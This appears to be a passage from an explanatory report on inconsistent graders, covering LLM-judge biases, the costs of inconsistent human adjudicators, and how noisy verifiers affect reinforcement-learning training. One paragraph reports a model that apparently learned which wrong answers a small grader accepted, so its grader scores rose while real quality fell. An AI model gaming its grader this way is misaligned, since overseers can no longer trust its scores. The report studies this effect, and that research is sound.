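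Agreement between people also depends on the question and on who answers it. When experts rated summaries, their alpha was 0.80 for factual consistency but 0.40 for relevance. Agreement between the experts and paid crowdworkers never exceeded 0.25. Haldar and Hockenmaier's best grader agreed with the experts much more closely than the crowdworkers did, reaching 0.73 on factual consistency.

Model graders also disagree with one another. After 50 votes each, Yagubyan's two graders favoured the same answer on 22 of 29 questions, with a kappa of 0.51. That many votes should remove most of the occasion noise, so the remaining disagreement mainly reflects a lasting difference between the two models, like that between two judges. This is one reason some developers use panels of graders.

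### What has improved in recent models

Norman and colleagues found almost no sign that graders favour longer answers regardless of quality, although earlier research had found that they did. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 in all 21 graders. They present this as progress since 2023, but GPT-4o, from May 2024, did about as well as models released in 2026, so the improvement is either fairly old or partly a product of the test. They used a single set of instructions and warn that the result may not hold for others.

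Another reason for caution is that Bellibatlu and colleagues found that people chose the longer answer in about 70% of usable MT-Bench comparisons. A grader that usually agrees with people should also choose longer answers fairly often. The two findings are compatible only if the graders tended to disagree with people when people had chosen the longer answer, or if the two studies' measures and samples differ enough to explain the discrepancy.

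Order effects have clearly shrunk in the best models. On JudgeBench, swapping the order of the answers changed 25% of verdicts from Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, but only about 2% of verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026. Comparing results across studies would exaggerate the progress. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B failed 20% of the swap tests run by Shi and colleagues, but only 8% of those run by Norman and colleagues, who used a temperature of 0 and a different set of pairs.

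Not every newer model has improved, however. GPT-5.4 had a position bias of 0.083, larger than GPT-4o's 0.045. Norman and colleagues had turned off or limited the reasoning that newer models do before answering, so GPT-5.4 might do better in normal use. But reasoning does not guarantee consistency. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 how to reason. Its scores conflicted with its comparisons 59% of the time, against 30% for the ordinary version. They suspect that training focused on mathematics had damaged its ability to grade.

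There is less evidence of progress on wording. Subasic and colleagues describe sensitivity to wording as universal in older and newer models, but their comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 measured how often the two models agreed with each other, not how either responded to new instructions. Their main experiment provides better evidence. Its newest model, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, had a kappa of 0.47 across the five wordings, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o.

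## What inconsistent decisions cost people and legal systems

A person who gets a harsh adjudicator can lose an income, a job or their freedom. These losses are hard to measure because people who win their cases differ from people who lose them. For example, people denied a disability pension are probably healthier than those who get one, and may find work more easily for that reason alone.

Economists use the differences between strict and lenient adjudicators as a natural experiment to measure the effects of a decision. Suppose a computer divides similar applicants at random between two examiners, one of whom approves 50 of every 100 and the other 30. Two years later, 24 of every 100 people in the lenient examiner's group have jobs, compared with 30 in the strict examiner's group. The groups started out alike, so the 20 extra approvals must explain why six fewer people have jobs. Approval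 therefore reduced employment by 6/20, or 30 percentage points, among the people whose approval depended on the examiner. The method doesn't measure the effect on people whom both examiners would have approved or both would have refused.

### Disability benefits

*Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) applied this method to about 2.2 million applications for Social Security Disability Insurance. The program pays Americans who can no longer do substantial work because of a lasting impairment. About 8,700 examiners decided the applications in 2005 and 2006, and computers gave nearly every new case to the next available examiner. The researchers measured each examiner's leniency by the share of other applicants the examiner approved, so an applicant's own case could not affect the measure.

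For an estimated 23% of applicants, the examiner determined whether they eventually got benefits. Another 57% would have got them whoever decided first, though often only on appeal, and 20% would never have got them. The 23% figure comes from comparing an examiner who approves nobody with one who approves everybody, and few examiners are near either extreme. Without the strictest and most lenient 1% of examiners, the share falls to just under 11%. If an average examiner in the same office had decided every case, only about 2% of applicants, or about 40,000 people in two years, would have had a different outcome.

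Like Fischman's minimum, these estimates may be too low, because they assume that lenient examiners would approve everyone strict examiners approve. This assumption is more plausible because examiners who were strict about one kind of impairment tended to be strict about others.

Two years after the first decision, approved applicants in the 23% whose outcome depended on the examiner were 28 percentage points less likely to have a job than they would have been without benefits, and earned $3,781 a year less. The average benefit in 2010 was about $13,500 a year, so people who lost benefits because of a strict examiner probably replaced only part of that money by working. The healthiest of them could often find work, but refusal did not raise employment among those with the most severe impairments. These figures don't show which decisions were wrong, because lenient examiners may have approved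 people who should not have qualified.

### Jail before trial

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, studied more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County. Soon after an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. Philadelphia's six bail judges rotated through morning, afternoon and night shifts, so people arrested at the same time of day saw different judges depending on the rota. Other judges handled the later stages of each case, which let the researchers separate the effect of bail from the effect of a severe trial judge.

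| Outcome | Effect of release, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Found guilty | −14.0 |
| Pleaded guilty | −10.8 |
| Missed a court date | +15.6 |
| Arrested again before the case ended | +18.9 |
| Arrested again after the case ended | −12.1 |
| In formal employment three to four years later | +9.4 |

These effects apply to defendants whose release depended on the judge. Released defendants had more opportunity to commit crimes before trial but fewer arrests afterwards, and the researchers found no detectable net effect on new crime over two years. They estimate that releasing one more such defendant had a net benefit of $55,143 to $99,124, after counting jail costs, crime, the cost of finding people who missed court, and defendants' lost income. The estimate leaves out any deterrent effect detention has on other people.

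Dobbie and Yang (2021) add that many of these harms can follow even a short detention that does not end in a conviction. After reviewing the wider research, they conclude that detention reduces missed court dates, but not by enough to justify the economic harm to defendants.

The dollar figure measures the cost of detention, not the cost of inconsistency. If every judge detained the average share of defendants, about as many people would go to jail and the total harm might hardly change. Inconsistency mainly affected who was harmed. To reduce the total harm, judges would have to detain fewer people or get better at choosing whom to detain.

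Differences between judges can also reveal a bias that the judges share. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used these differences to identify borderline defendants in the same two places. If judges accepted the same risk from everyone, borderline black and white defendants would be rearrested equally often after release. But the white defendants were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their cases ended, so judges had required black defendants to pose a lower risk to be released. Both black and white judges showed this bias, which a comparison of judges' average severity would have missed.

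### When judges differ over the penalty

Inconsistent punishment may also change how well the law deters people. Suppose a company can save $8,000 by dumping waste illegally, and inspectors always find out. In one court, the judge fines every offender $10,000. In another, each case is equally likely to go to a judge who fines offenders $4,000 or one who fines them $16,000. The expected fine is $10,000 in both courts, so a risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome, will obey the law in either. But if two companies dump waste anyway, the inconsistent court may fine one four times as much as the other for the same offence.

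In a more general analysis, *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* similarly finds that people are indifferent to uncertainty about sanctions if it comes from legally irrelevant factors.

The result changes if people care about risk. A company that dislikes risk will fear the inconsistent court more, while someone who mainly dreads the first years in prison may fear it less, because eight years seems much less than four times as bad as two. The result also depends on people not knowing which judge they will get. A company that expects the lenient judge will dump the waste and pay $4,000.

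### When judges differ over the rule

Judges can also disagree about what the law forbids. Many rules demand only "reasonable" care, so a company has to guess how much care a court will require. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that this uncertainty can make people either too careful or not careful enough. That working paper preceded *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

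Suppose each tonne of a factory's pollution does $1,000 of harm. Each of the first 10 tonnes earns the factory more than $1,000, and each tonne after that earns it less, so the best level for society is 10 tonnes. A factory that exceeds the limit must pay for all the harm it has caused, but judges disagree about what the limit is.

| Where judges set the limit | Expected damages at 9 tonnes | At 10 tonnes | At 11 tonnes | What the factory does |
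|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 10 tonnes | $0 | $0 | $11,000 | Emits 10 tonnes |
| Anywhere from 8 to 12, with equal odds | $2,250 | $5,000 | $8,250 | Emits less than 10 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 20, with equal odds | $4,050 | $5,000 | $6,050 | Emits 10 tonnes |
| No fixed limit: half of judges find against the factory at any level | $4,500 | $5,000 | $5,500 | Emits more than 10 |

When limits range from 8 to 12 tonnes, the factory loses a little over $1,000 in profit by cutting pollution from 10 tonnes to 9, but it saves $2,750 in expected damages. Most of the saving comes from its chance of losing in court falling from 50% to 25%. When the chance of losing is 50% whatever the factory does, the eleventh tonne earns almost $1,000 and adds only $500 to expected damages, so the factory pollutes more.

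Calfee and Craswell express the two effects in one formula. Let x be the amount of pollution, x* the best amount for society, L(x) the harm, and F(x) the probability that a court finds against the factory. At x*, a small increase in pollution changes the factory's expected profit at the rate

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the probability rise with x. The first term is the extra harm the factory expects not to pay for, which tempts it to pollute more. The second is the increased risk of having to pay for all the harm, which makes it more careful. With limits from 8 to 12, the terms are $500 and $2,500 per tonne, so caution wins.

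In the second and third rows of the table, the judges' limits average exactly 10 tonnes, so the judges are unbiased. The factory in the second row is still too careful. This is evidence that inconsistency can matter even without repeated error in one direction, because scatter in a legal rule can push everyone's behaviour the same way.

The outcome also depends on how courts calculate damages. If a factory pays only for the harm above the judge's limit, a small violation costs very little, and uncertainty can only lead to too much pollution. Courts could correct this by dividing the damages by the probability of liability, which in the example means doubling them. The same multiplier would be too large if the factory already paid for all the harm. Calfee and Craswell drew these conclusions from a model in which firms maximise profit and know the spread of possible limits, and did not measure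 how real firms behave.

In *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (1994), law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell ask when more accurate courts are worth their cost. They show that punishing innocent people weakens deterrence just as acquitting guilty people does. Suppose courts fine 90% of people who break a rule and 10% of those who obey it. If the fine is $10,000, breaking the rule raises the expected fine from $1,000 to $9,000. The $8,000 difference is the fine multiplied by 0.8, the courts' Youden's J (90% minus 10%). Raising the fine to $12,500 would restore the full $10,000 of deterrence, but innocent people who were fined would also pay more.

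Their *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (1996) adds that measuring losses more precisely improves behaviour only if people can foresee those losses when they act. A careless driver does not know whether the next pedestrian is a surgeon or a student. If courts awarded the average loss every time, drivers would have the same reason to take care as if courts calculated each loss exactly. But some victims would receive too little and others too much, so accuracy can still matter to the people in the case.

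### Settlements and appeals

A settlement saves both sides the cost of a trial. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning, the plaintiff should accept anything above $35,000 and the defendant should pay anything up to $65,000, so they can settle even though neither can predict the outcome. But if the plaintiff hopes for a generous judge and puts the chance at 75%, while the defendant puts it at 40%, the plaintiff will want at least $60,000 and the defendant will offer at most $55,000, so they won't settle.

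Inconsistency therefore hinders settlement when it leads the two sides to forecast different outcomes. Their forecasts may converge once they know which judge they have and how that judge usually rules. The argument is plausible but includes no estimate of how many extra trials inconsistent judges cause.

Settlements are not always a saving. The closest equivalent in criminal court is a guilty plea, and a harsh bail judge makes defendants more likely to plead guilty. Dobbie and colleagues think this happens because detention weakens defendants' bargaining position.

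Disability claims provide better evidence on appeals. Maestas and colleagues estimate that the choice of examiner could change the first decision for 60% of applicants, but the final outcome for 23%. Appeals and repeat applications therefore remove much of the difference between examiners. About three-quarters of the refused applicants who appealed to a judge eventually won.

Correcting a decision on appeal takes a long time. In 2006, the average applicant waited 131 days for a first decision, 811 days for a ruling by an administrative law judge, and 1,720 days if the case reached a federal court. A reviewing court may also remand a case, or send it back for another decision, which adds to the wait. Applicants must keep their earnings below a set limit while they wait. More than a third of those refused did not appeal to a judge, so a strict examiner's decision was more likely to stand against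 them.

Inconsistency does not account for all of this delay. Applicants can present new evidence on appeal, and some would have appealed against any refusal.

### Choosing a judge

Litigants can exploit stable differences between judges if they can influence who hears their case. The two judges in Fischman's bounds would grant 30 and 60 of the same 100 claims. Random assignment would produce 45 grants on average, but there would be 60 if every applicant could choose the more generous judge. If the two judges granted entirely different claims, applicants who chose the right judge could win 90. Level noise and pattern noise both create such opportunities, but occasion noise does not, because litigants cannot predict it.

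Some American federal courts have made it easy for plaintiffs to choose their judge. Congress has divided many federal districts into geographical divisions, and in some of them one judge hears all or nearly all civil cases. In November 2022, opponents of abortion challenged the government's approval of the drug mifepristone in Amarillo, Texas, where new civil cases went to Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk. He ruled for them in April 2023, but the Supreme Court unanimously held in June 2024 that they had no right to bring the case. In Waco, also in Texas, Judge Alan Albright received nearly a quarter of the country's new patent suits in 2021. In July 2022, the district's chief judge began distributing Waco's patent cases at random among a dozen judges.

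In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, called for district courts to assign judges at random from across the whole district when someone sues to block or compel a state or federal policy. The guidance did not bind the district courts, which have legal authority to divide their own cases. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, said later that month that it would not change its system.

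In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to block a policy for people who are not part of the case. This reduced what a plaintiff could gain by choosing a judge. But the Court left class actions available and did not decide whether a judge may set aside a federal regulation for everyone, so a plaintiff could still gain a great deal from a sympathetic judge.

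These cases show that litigants can choose a judge, but not how much harm this does. Critics argue that the practice damages trust in the courts and lets one judge's views determine national policy. There is less sign of a problem where people have little chance to choose. Dobbie and colleagues considered whether defendants might time their surrender to the police to get a lenient bail judge, but found that judges' leniency was unrelated to the characteristics of the defendants they saw.

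### Unfair audits and later compliance

People may also become less willing to obey the law after an unfair decision. Lancee, Rossel and Kasper tested this in an online game with 501 people in Britain (*When the agency wants too much*, 2023). In each of 18 rounds, participants received an income and decided how much to report for tax at 25%. A computer audited 40% of reports and charged a fine of twice the tax that seemed to be missing. In most rounds, participants knew that an audit might overestimate their income by 10% or 50%, so even an honest person could be fined.

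The possibility of an unfair audit made people report about 3 to 4 percentage points more of their income, but the size of the possible overestimate made no clear difference. But after people experienced an unfair audit, the share of income they reported in the next round fell by 6.5 percentage points relative to people who had not been audited, and by 5 points relative to those who had had a fair audit. The most honest third of participants hardly reacted.

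One or two points of this drop may come from the experiment's design. Unfair audits happened mostly in rounds with a high risk of overestimation, when people were already reporting more, and the next round usually carried a lower risk. The errors always went against the taxpayer, so the experiment tested how people react to bias rather than how they react to learning that another examiner would have treated them better.

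Audits that miss evasion may also reduce compliance. Lancee and colleagues cite studies of American and British tax returns in which people reported less income after an audit that found nothing, and more after one that found unpaid tax. If missed evasion does reduce compliance, the government loses revenue from the differences between examiners that Feinstein estimated, both in the year of the audit and in later years.

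## Whether random grading errors cancel out in training

Grading errors in training can change how a model behaves later, just as unfair audits can change how taxpayers behave. Researchers disagree about how much random grading errors cancel out over many rounds of training.

Researchers mostly study this question without a model grader. An answer key or a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code gives the right output) provides verdicts that are nearly always correct, and the researchers then add errors to them. Training with this kind of check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and whatever checks the answers is called a verifier.

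### Why errors should slow learning without stopping it

Rad and colleagues start with a model that answers one question many times. Let p be the share of its answers that are bad. The grader accepts good answers with probability a and bad ones with probability b, so Youden's J is a − b. An accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0.

1. The average reward in a large group of answers is q = a(1 − p) + bp, which simplifies to a − Jp. Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
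2. GRPO subtracts q from each reward and divides by σ. A good answer earns a on average, so its expected advantage is (a − q)/σ, or Jp/σ. A bad answer earns b on average, which gives it an expected advantage of −J(1 − p)/σ. The gap between the two is J/σ.
3. Training changes p through an internal score z, the log-odds of a bad answer. A bad answer with advantage A moves z by A(1 − p), and a good answer with advantage A moves it by −Ap. Weighting each kind of answer by how often it occurs, the expected change in z is −p(1 − p) × J/σ.
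4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which brings in the same factor again.

The result is an equation for how fast the share of bad answers changes:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives some good answers and some bad ones, so bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move either way.

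A grader that accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones has a J of 0.7. If half the answers to a question are bad, the average reward is 0.55 and σ is 0.497, so p falls at a rate of 0.088η. With a perfect grader, σ is 0.5 and p falls at a rate of 0.125η, so training with the imperfect grader is about 70% as fast.

The speed is close to J only when good and bad answers are about equally common, because the errors also change σ. For the same grader, the equation gives these speeds:

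| Share of answers that are bad | Speed compared with a perfect grader |
|---|---|
| 99% | 17% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 1% | 23% |

On a hard question, a perfect grader gives the rare right answer a very large advantage. Mistaken acceptances increase the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, and dividing by a larger σ shrinks that advantage. Mistaken rejections also increase σ and shrink advantages once the model is nearly always right. Doubling the training time eventually cuts the remaining bad answers to a quarter with a perfect grader, but only to half with one that sometimes rejects good answers. Rad and colleagues suggest that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, which is about right for questions of medium difficulty but too optimistic for very hard ones.

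### What the equation assumes

The derivation requires that the chance of an error depend only on whether the answer is good or bad. If the grader makes more mistakes on answers of a certain style, a single J no longer describes it. The derivation also assumes small training steps, new answers from the current model in every round, and groups large enough for averages to be reliable. A model that never gives a good answer to a question cannot learn to answer it, because the rewards have nothing to strengthen. The equation also treats each question separately, so it leaves out anything a model learns on one question and uses on another.

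It also leaves out the KL penalty, a term that pulls the model back towards its starting version. With this penalty, training settles where the pull balances the push from the rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that random errors then lower the final accuracy, however long the training lasts. If β is the strength of the penalty, their formula for the balance point amounts to:

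final odds of a good answer = starting odds × exp(J/(βσ))

If a model starts out right half the time, a strong penalty (β = 2) would stop its progress at 76% accuracy with a perfect grader and at 68% with the grader from the example. With the penalty, noise therefore lowers final accuracy as well as slowing training. The objection is weaker for developers who train without the penalty, which *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes as common practice.

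### Tests with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty. Unit tests gave the true verdict on each program, and the researchers flipped it at random with chosen probabilities. They trained the model five times at each setting and measured how many of 594 new problems it solved on the first attempt.

| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Problems solved |
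|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Learning changed direction at the point the equation predicts. At a J of 0.7, the model gained 5.8 points, about 73% of the 8 points it gained with perfect verdicts. But every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment cannot show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training or levelled off at a lower score.

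At a J of 0.3, accepting bad answers did more damage than rejecting good ones, which the equation can explain. When only 12.8% of answers are good, mistaken rejections leave most rewards at zero and σ small, so the few right answers that pass get a large advantage. By the equation, the model should initially learn more than twice as fast from the grader that rejects too many answers as from the one that accepts too many. The order reverses late in training, when most answers are good and mistaken rejections become the main source of spread in the rewards.

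Other tests also show that models can learn despite a lot of random noise, but the losses vary widely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on long sums and found that moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final score. Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of verdicts on mathematics problems, for a J of 0.5. The average score under GRPO was 32.2%, compared with 37.4% with clean rewards. That comparison exaggerates the damage because they scored the noisy run after only 200 steps and the clean run after full training. They also trained only once in each condition.

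El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses in some models. With 30% of bad answers accepted and 40% of good ones rejected, Qwen3-4B scored 24.9% on a mathematics test, down from 52.2% with clean rewards. Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points at the same error rates. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that these runs used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training. The runs also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one training step can change the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised a noisy score by about 6 points, so the training method may have caused part of the loss.

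J does not explain every result, however. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on a fixed share of questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the equation implies only slower learning.

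### Flipping a whole group or a single answer

Errors at the same rate can do different amounts of damage depending on which verdicts they change together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short Python problems with three unit tests each. The model wrote 16 answers to a problem, and each answer's reward was the share of tests it passed. The researchers flipped the test results in four ways:

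- each result of each answer separately
- all three results of an answer together
- one test's results for every answer in the group
- every result for every answer in the group.

Flipping the whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability f, the expected advantage is (1 − f) × A + f × (−A), or (1 − 2f)A. In the earlier example of eight answers, the two right ones each had an advantage of +1.73. With a 30% chance of a flip, their average advantage falls to +0.69, or 40% of the clean signal. The model takes some steps in exactly the wrong direction, but it takes more in the right one.

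Flipping individual grades also gives a J of 1 − 2f, but it changes how the answers in a group compare with each other. If all eight answers are wrong and the grader mistakenly accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, more than a right answer received in the example. A whole-group flip would give all eight the same grade, so the model would learn nothing from them. On a question the model gets right once in 20 attempts, flipping 10% of individual grades leaves about 50% of the clean signal in a large group, whereas flipping whole groups at the same rate leaves 80%.

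The scores fit this account. They show the average share of tests passed on 90 new problems at the end of training, with a 10% flip rate:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results across the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results of one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

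Most of the noisy settings had only one or two training runs, so the order within each pair of rows means little. The whole-group setting has more support, with three to six runs at each flip rate. In that setting, Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of its clean score at flip rates up to 20% and lost about 2 points at 30%. At 40%, its best score fell by 8 points.

The evidence for these small losses is weaker than it looks. At a flip rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it does not account for uncertainty from the choice of problems. Whole-group flips are also the mildest of the four kinds, and few real graders make them. Training also gave a fixed penalty to answers without a code block, and the researchers never flipped that penalty. This probably explains why, even at a 50% flip rate, when test results carry no information on average,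 the model's best score was 0.60, up from 0.49 before training.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with real model graders, which read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the trained model finished at 0.869, close to the clean result. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the grader's scores kept rising. There was only one run per grader, but random flips do not produce that pattern, which looks more like a model learning which wrong answers its grader accepts.

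### The claim that wrong rewards work almost as well

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that a model could improve at mathematics even with worthless rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a common test, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding the model for matching wrong answers also seemed to work, leaving it within 5% of a model trained on correct labels. Some researchers took this to mean that the quality of training data hardly mattered.

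In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the supposedly wrong labels and found that eight of the first 20 were right. Some problems had several correct answers but the original key listed only one, and some labels gave the correct answer in a different form. They asked GPT-5 Pro for every correct answer to each problem, compared the labels with these answers using a program and a model grader, and then inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems whose labels were actually wrong.

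The same model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 after training on this cleaned-up set of wrong labels than after training on correct labels, and 10 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. It still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but it solved fewer problems when both had several attempts. Training had made it more likely to give answers it already favoured.

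This also shows a limit of the equation. Labels that reject every right answer and accept some wrong ones have a negative J, which should lead to collapse, but the model improved slightly on single attempts. This is probably because the rewards also taught it to present its answers properly, a habit that carries over from one question to the next.

Zhu and Kang tested real mistakes too. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for teaching models to turn questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This is stronger evidence about ordinary practice than experiments with artificial flips, because people made these errors while trying to label the data correctly.

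Their discovery of correct labels among the wrong ones does not explain why a model would improve when its rewards are random. Random rewards have a J of zero, so something outside the equation must cause the improvement. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. One is that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as working through a problem in code. Another is that the model had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them from memory, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. The third is that strong models improve under almost any reward. The gains from random rewards were small or absent in Llama and OLMo2 models and mostly disappeared on a newer test, AIME 2025, so they are poor evidence that grading errors are harmless in general.

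### Fresh flips and fixed labels

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different errors. If a grader makes a fresh error 5% of the time in each direction on 100 questions, J is 0.9 on every question, and by the equation the model learns all of them slightly more slowly. If the grader is instead perfect but the key has a wrong answer for ten of the questions, J is 1 on 90 questions and negative on the other ten, where right answers never earn a reward and the wrong answer in the key always does. Averaging over the questions hides this difference. More training helps when the errors are fresh, but it makes the wrong answer more common on the ten mislabelled questions.

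Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sides along roughly these lines. Plesner and colleagues chose anew which grades to flip each time a problem came up, and they acknowledge that they did not test persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang used fixed labels made from the model's own mistakes. The model could easily produce those wrong answers again, and it earned more than twice as much reward from the wrong labels as from the correct ones.

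A fixed error does not always do much harm, though. The 2026 paper *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* distinguishes wrong labels that the model sometimes gives as an answer, which training reinforces, from those it never gives. In the second case, all the model's answers to the question earn zero, so it learns nothing from that question.

When Zhu and Kang labelled problems with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. By the reasoning above, such labels should be fairly harmless, since a model will rarely match them. One possible reason for the drop is that GRPO magnifies rare rewards. In a group of 16, a single chance match gets an advantage of +3.87, so even occasional matches can change the model substantially.

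Models also differ in how well they withstand fixed errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments that replaced correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% of them did little harm in most settings. Qwen models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science but got worse at 50% on graph problems, as did Llama models. By contrast, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong and found no safe level. Models probably learn methods from the correct labels that also work on the mislabelled questions, and how much this helps seems to depend on the model's existing knowledge. So whether errors are fresh or fixed explains the direction of most results, but not their size.

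A result that holds only for fresh errors, which vary randomly from run to run, is useful for model graders only to the extent that their errors are fresh. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on summaries, a majority vote over three runs raised Qwen 3's J by only 0.02. The rise would have been about 0.19 if all its errors had been fresh and equally common in both directions. The result therefore covers the smaller part of such a grader's errors, and those tied to a kind of question or answer need separate treatment.

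### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a grader errs in each direction, they can adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel on average. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with (r − b)/J, where b is the share of bad answers accepted. For the grader with a J of 0.7, an accepted answer then earns 1.14 and a rejected one earns −0.29. Good answers average 1 (0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29) and bad answers average 0, as they would with a perfect grader.

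This correction can only rescale the advantages, because subtracting the group's mean removes the b and leaves the original advantage divided by J. If training then divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the J cancels too and the correction has no effect. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore use a version of GRPO that skips this division, or else estimate what the standard deviation would have been without errors. Without the division, the correction restores the average strength of the signal, which matters most when a KL penalty opposes it, but gives no information about which verdicts were wrong.

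When the grader accepted 10% of bad answers and rejected 20% of good ones, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on school mathematics problems from 69.4% to 71.2%, while clean rewards gave 74.3%. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with clean rewards. A method that only undid the noise should not beat perfect grading, so larger steps may have suited that model. With two real reward models (models trained to score answers), the gains were between 2.3 and 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 points or less on programming problems.

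The correction fails when wrong labels stay the same throughout training. Zhu and Kang tried a related method and gave it the true error rates, which a developer would not normally have. With half the labels wrong, neither this method nor any of the four other improved training methods they tested clearly beat ordinary GRPO. On the database questions, the corrected runs scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than training on clean data. A single pair of error rates for the whole dataset cannot fix questions on which wrong answers are rewarded, because enlarging a misleading advantage pushes the model further in the wrong direction.

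Estimating the error rates also requires answers whose correctness is already known. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their training problems for this, about 1,500 in one dataset. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot, in general, detect which accepted answers are wrong just by observing training. They add a correction based on audits, in which someone independently checks a portion of the answers. For wrong labels, Gupta and Joshi found that the only remedy that had worked was checking the labels again.

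Majority voting is a simpler remedy for fresh errors. If the grader with a J of 0.7 makes only fresh errors, a majority vote over three gradings accepts 97% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, which raises J to 0.87. Voting triples the cost of grading, so it is worthwhile only if training for longer with single gradings would cost more.

### Choosing the best-scored answer

Developers also use grades to pick one answer out of many, either to show to a user or to add to a set of training examples. Random errors do more harm here because the choice is made once, so later grades can't offset a mistake.

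Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and the grader's score is the true quality plus random noise with the same variance. The best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than the model's typical answer, and a perfect grader would give it the highest score. The noisy scores have twice the variance of quality, so their correlation with it is 1/√2, or 0.71. The answer with the highest noisy score is therefore on average only 1.25 standard deviations better than typical (0.71 × 1.77).

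The winning score also overstates the winner's quality. It averages 2.5 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, and half of that lead is luck. Reporting the best of many checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) inflates scores in the same way, which is one reason to trust the final scores in these experiments more than the peaks.

A developer could make up the loss by generating more answers, but the noisy grader would need about 100 to match a perfect grader's result with 16. Improving the grading is more efficient. For example, averaging four independent scores for each of the 16 answers cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the expected quality of the winner to 1.58.

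With a grader that only accepts or rejects, extra answers soon stop helping. In the earlier case, the model is right once in 20 attempts, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Only 32% of the accepted answers are right, so a developer who picks one of them at random has at most a 32% chance of getting a right answer, however many the model generates. With a perfect grader, the developer would get a right answer from 16 attempts 56% of the time.

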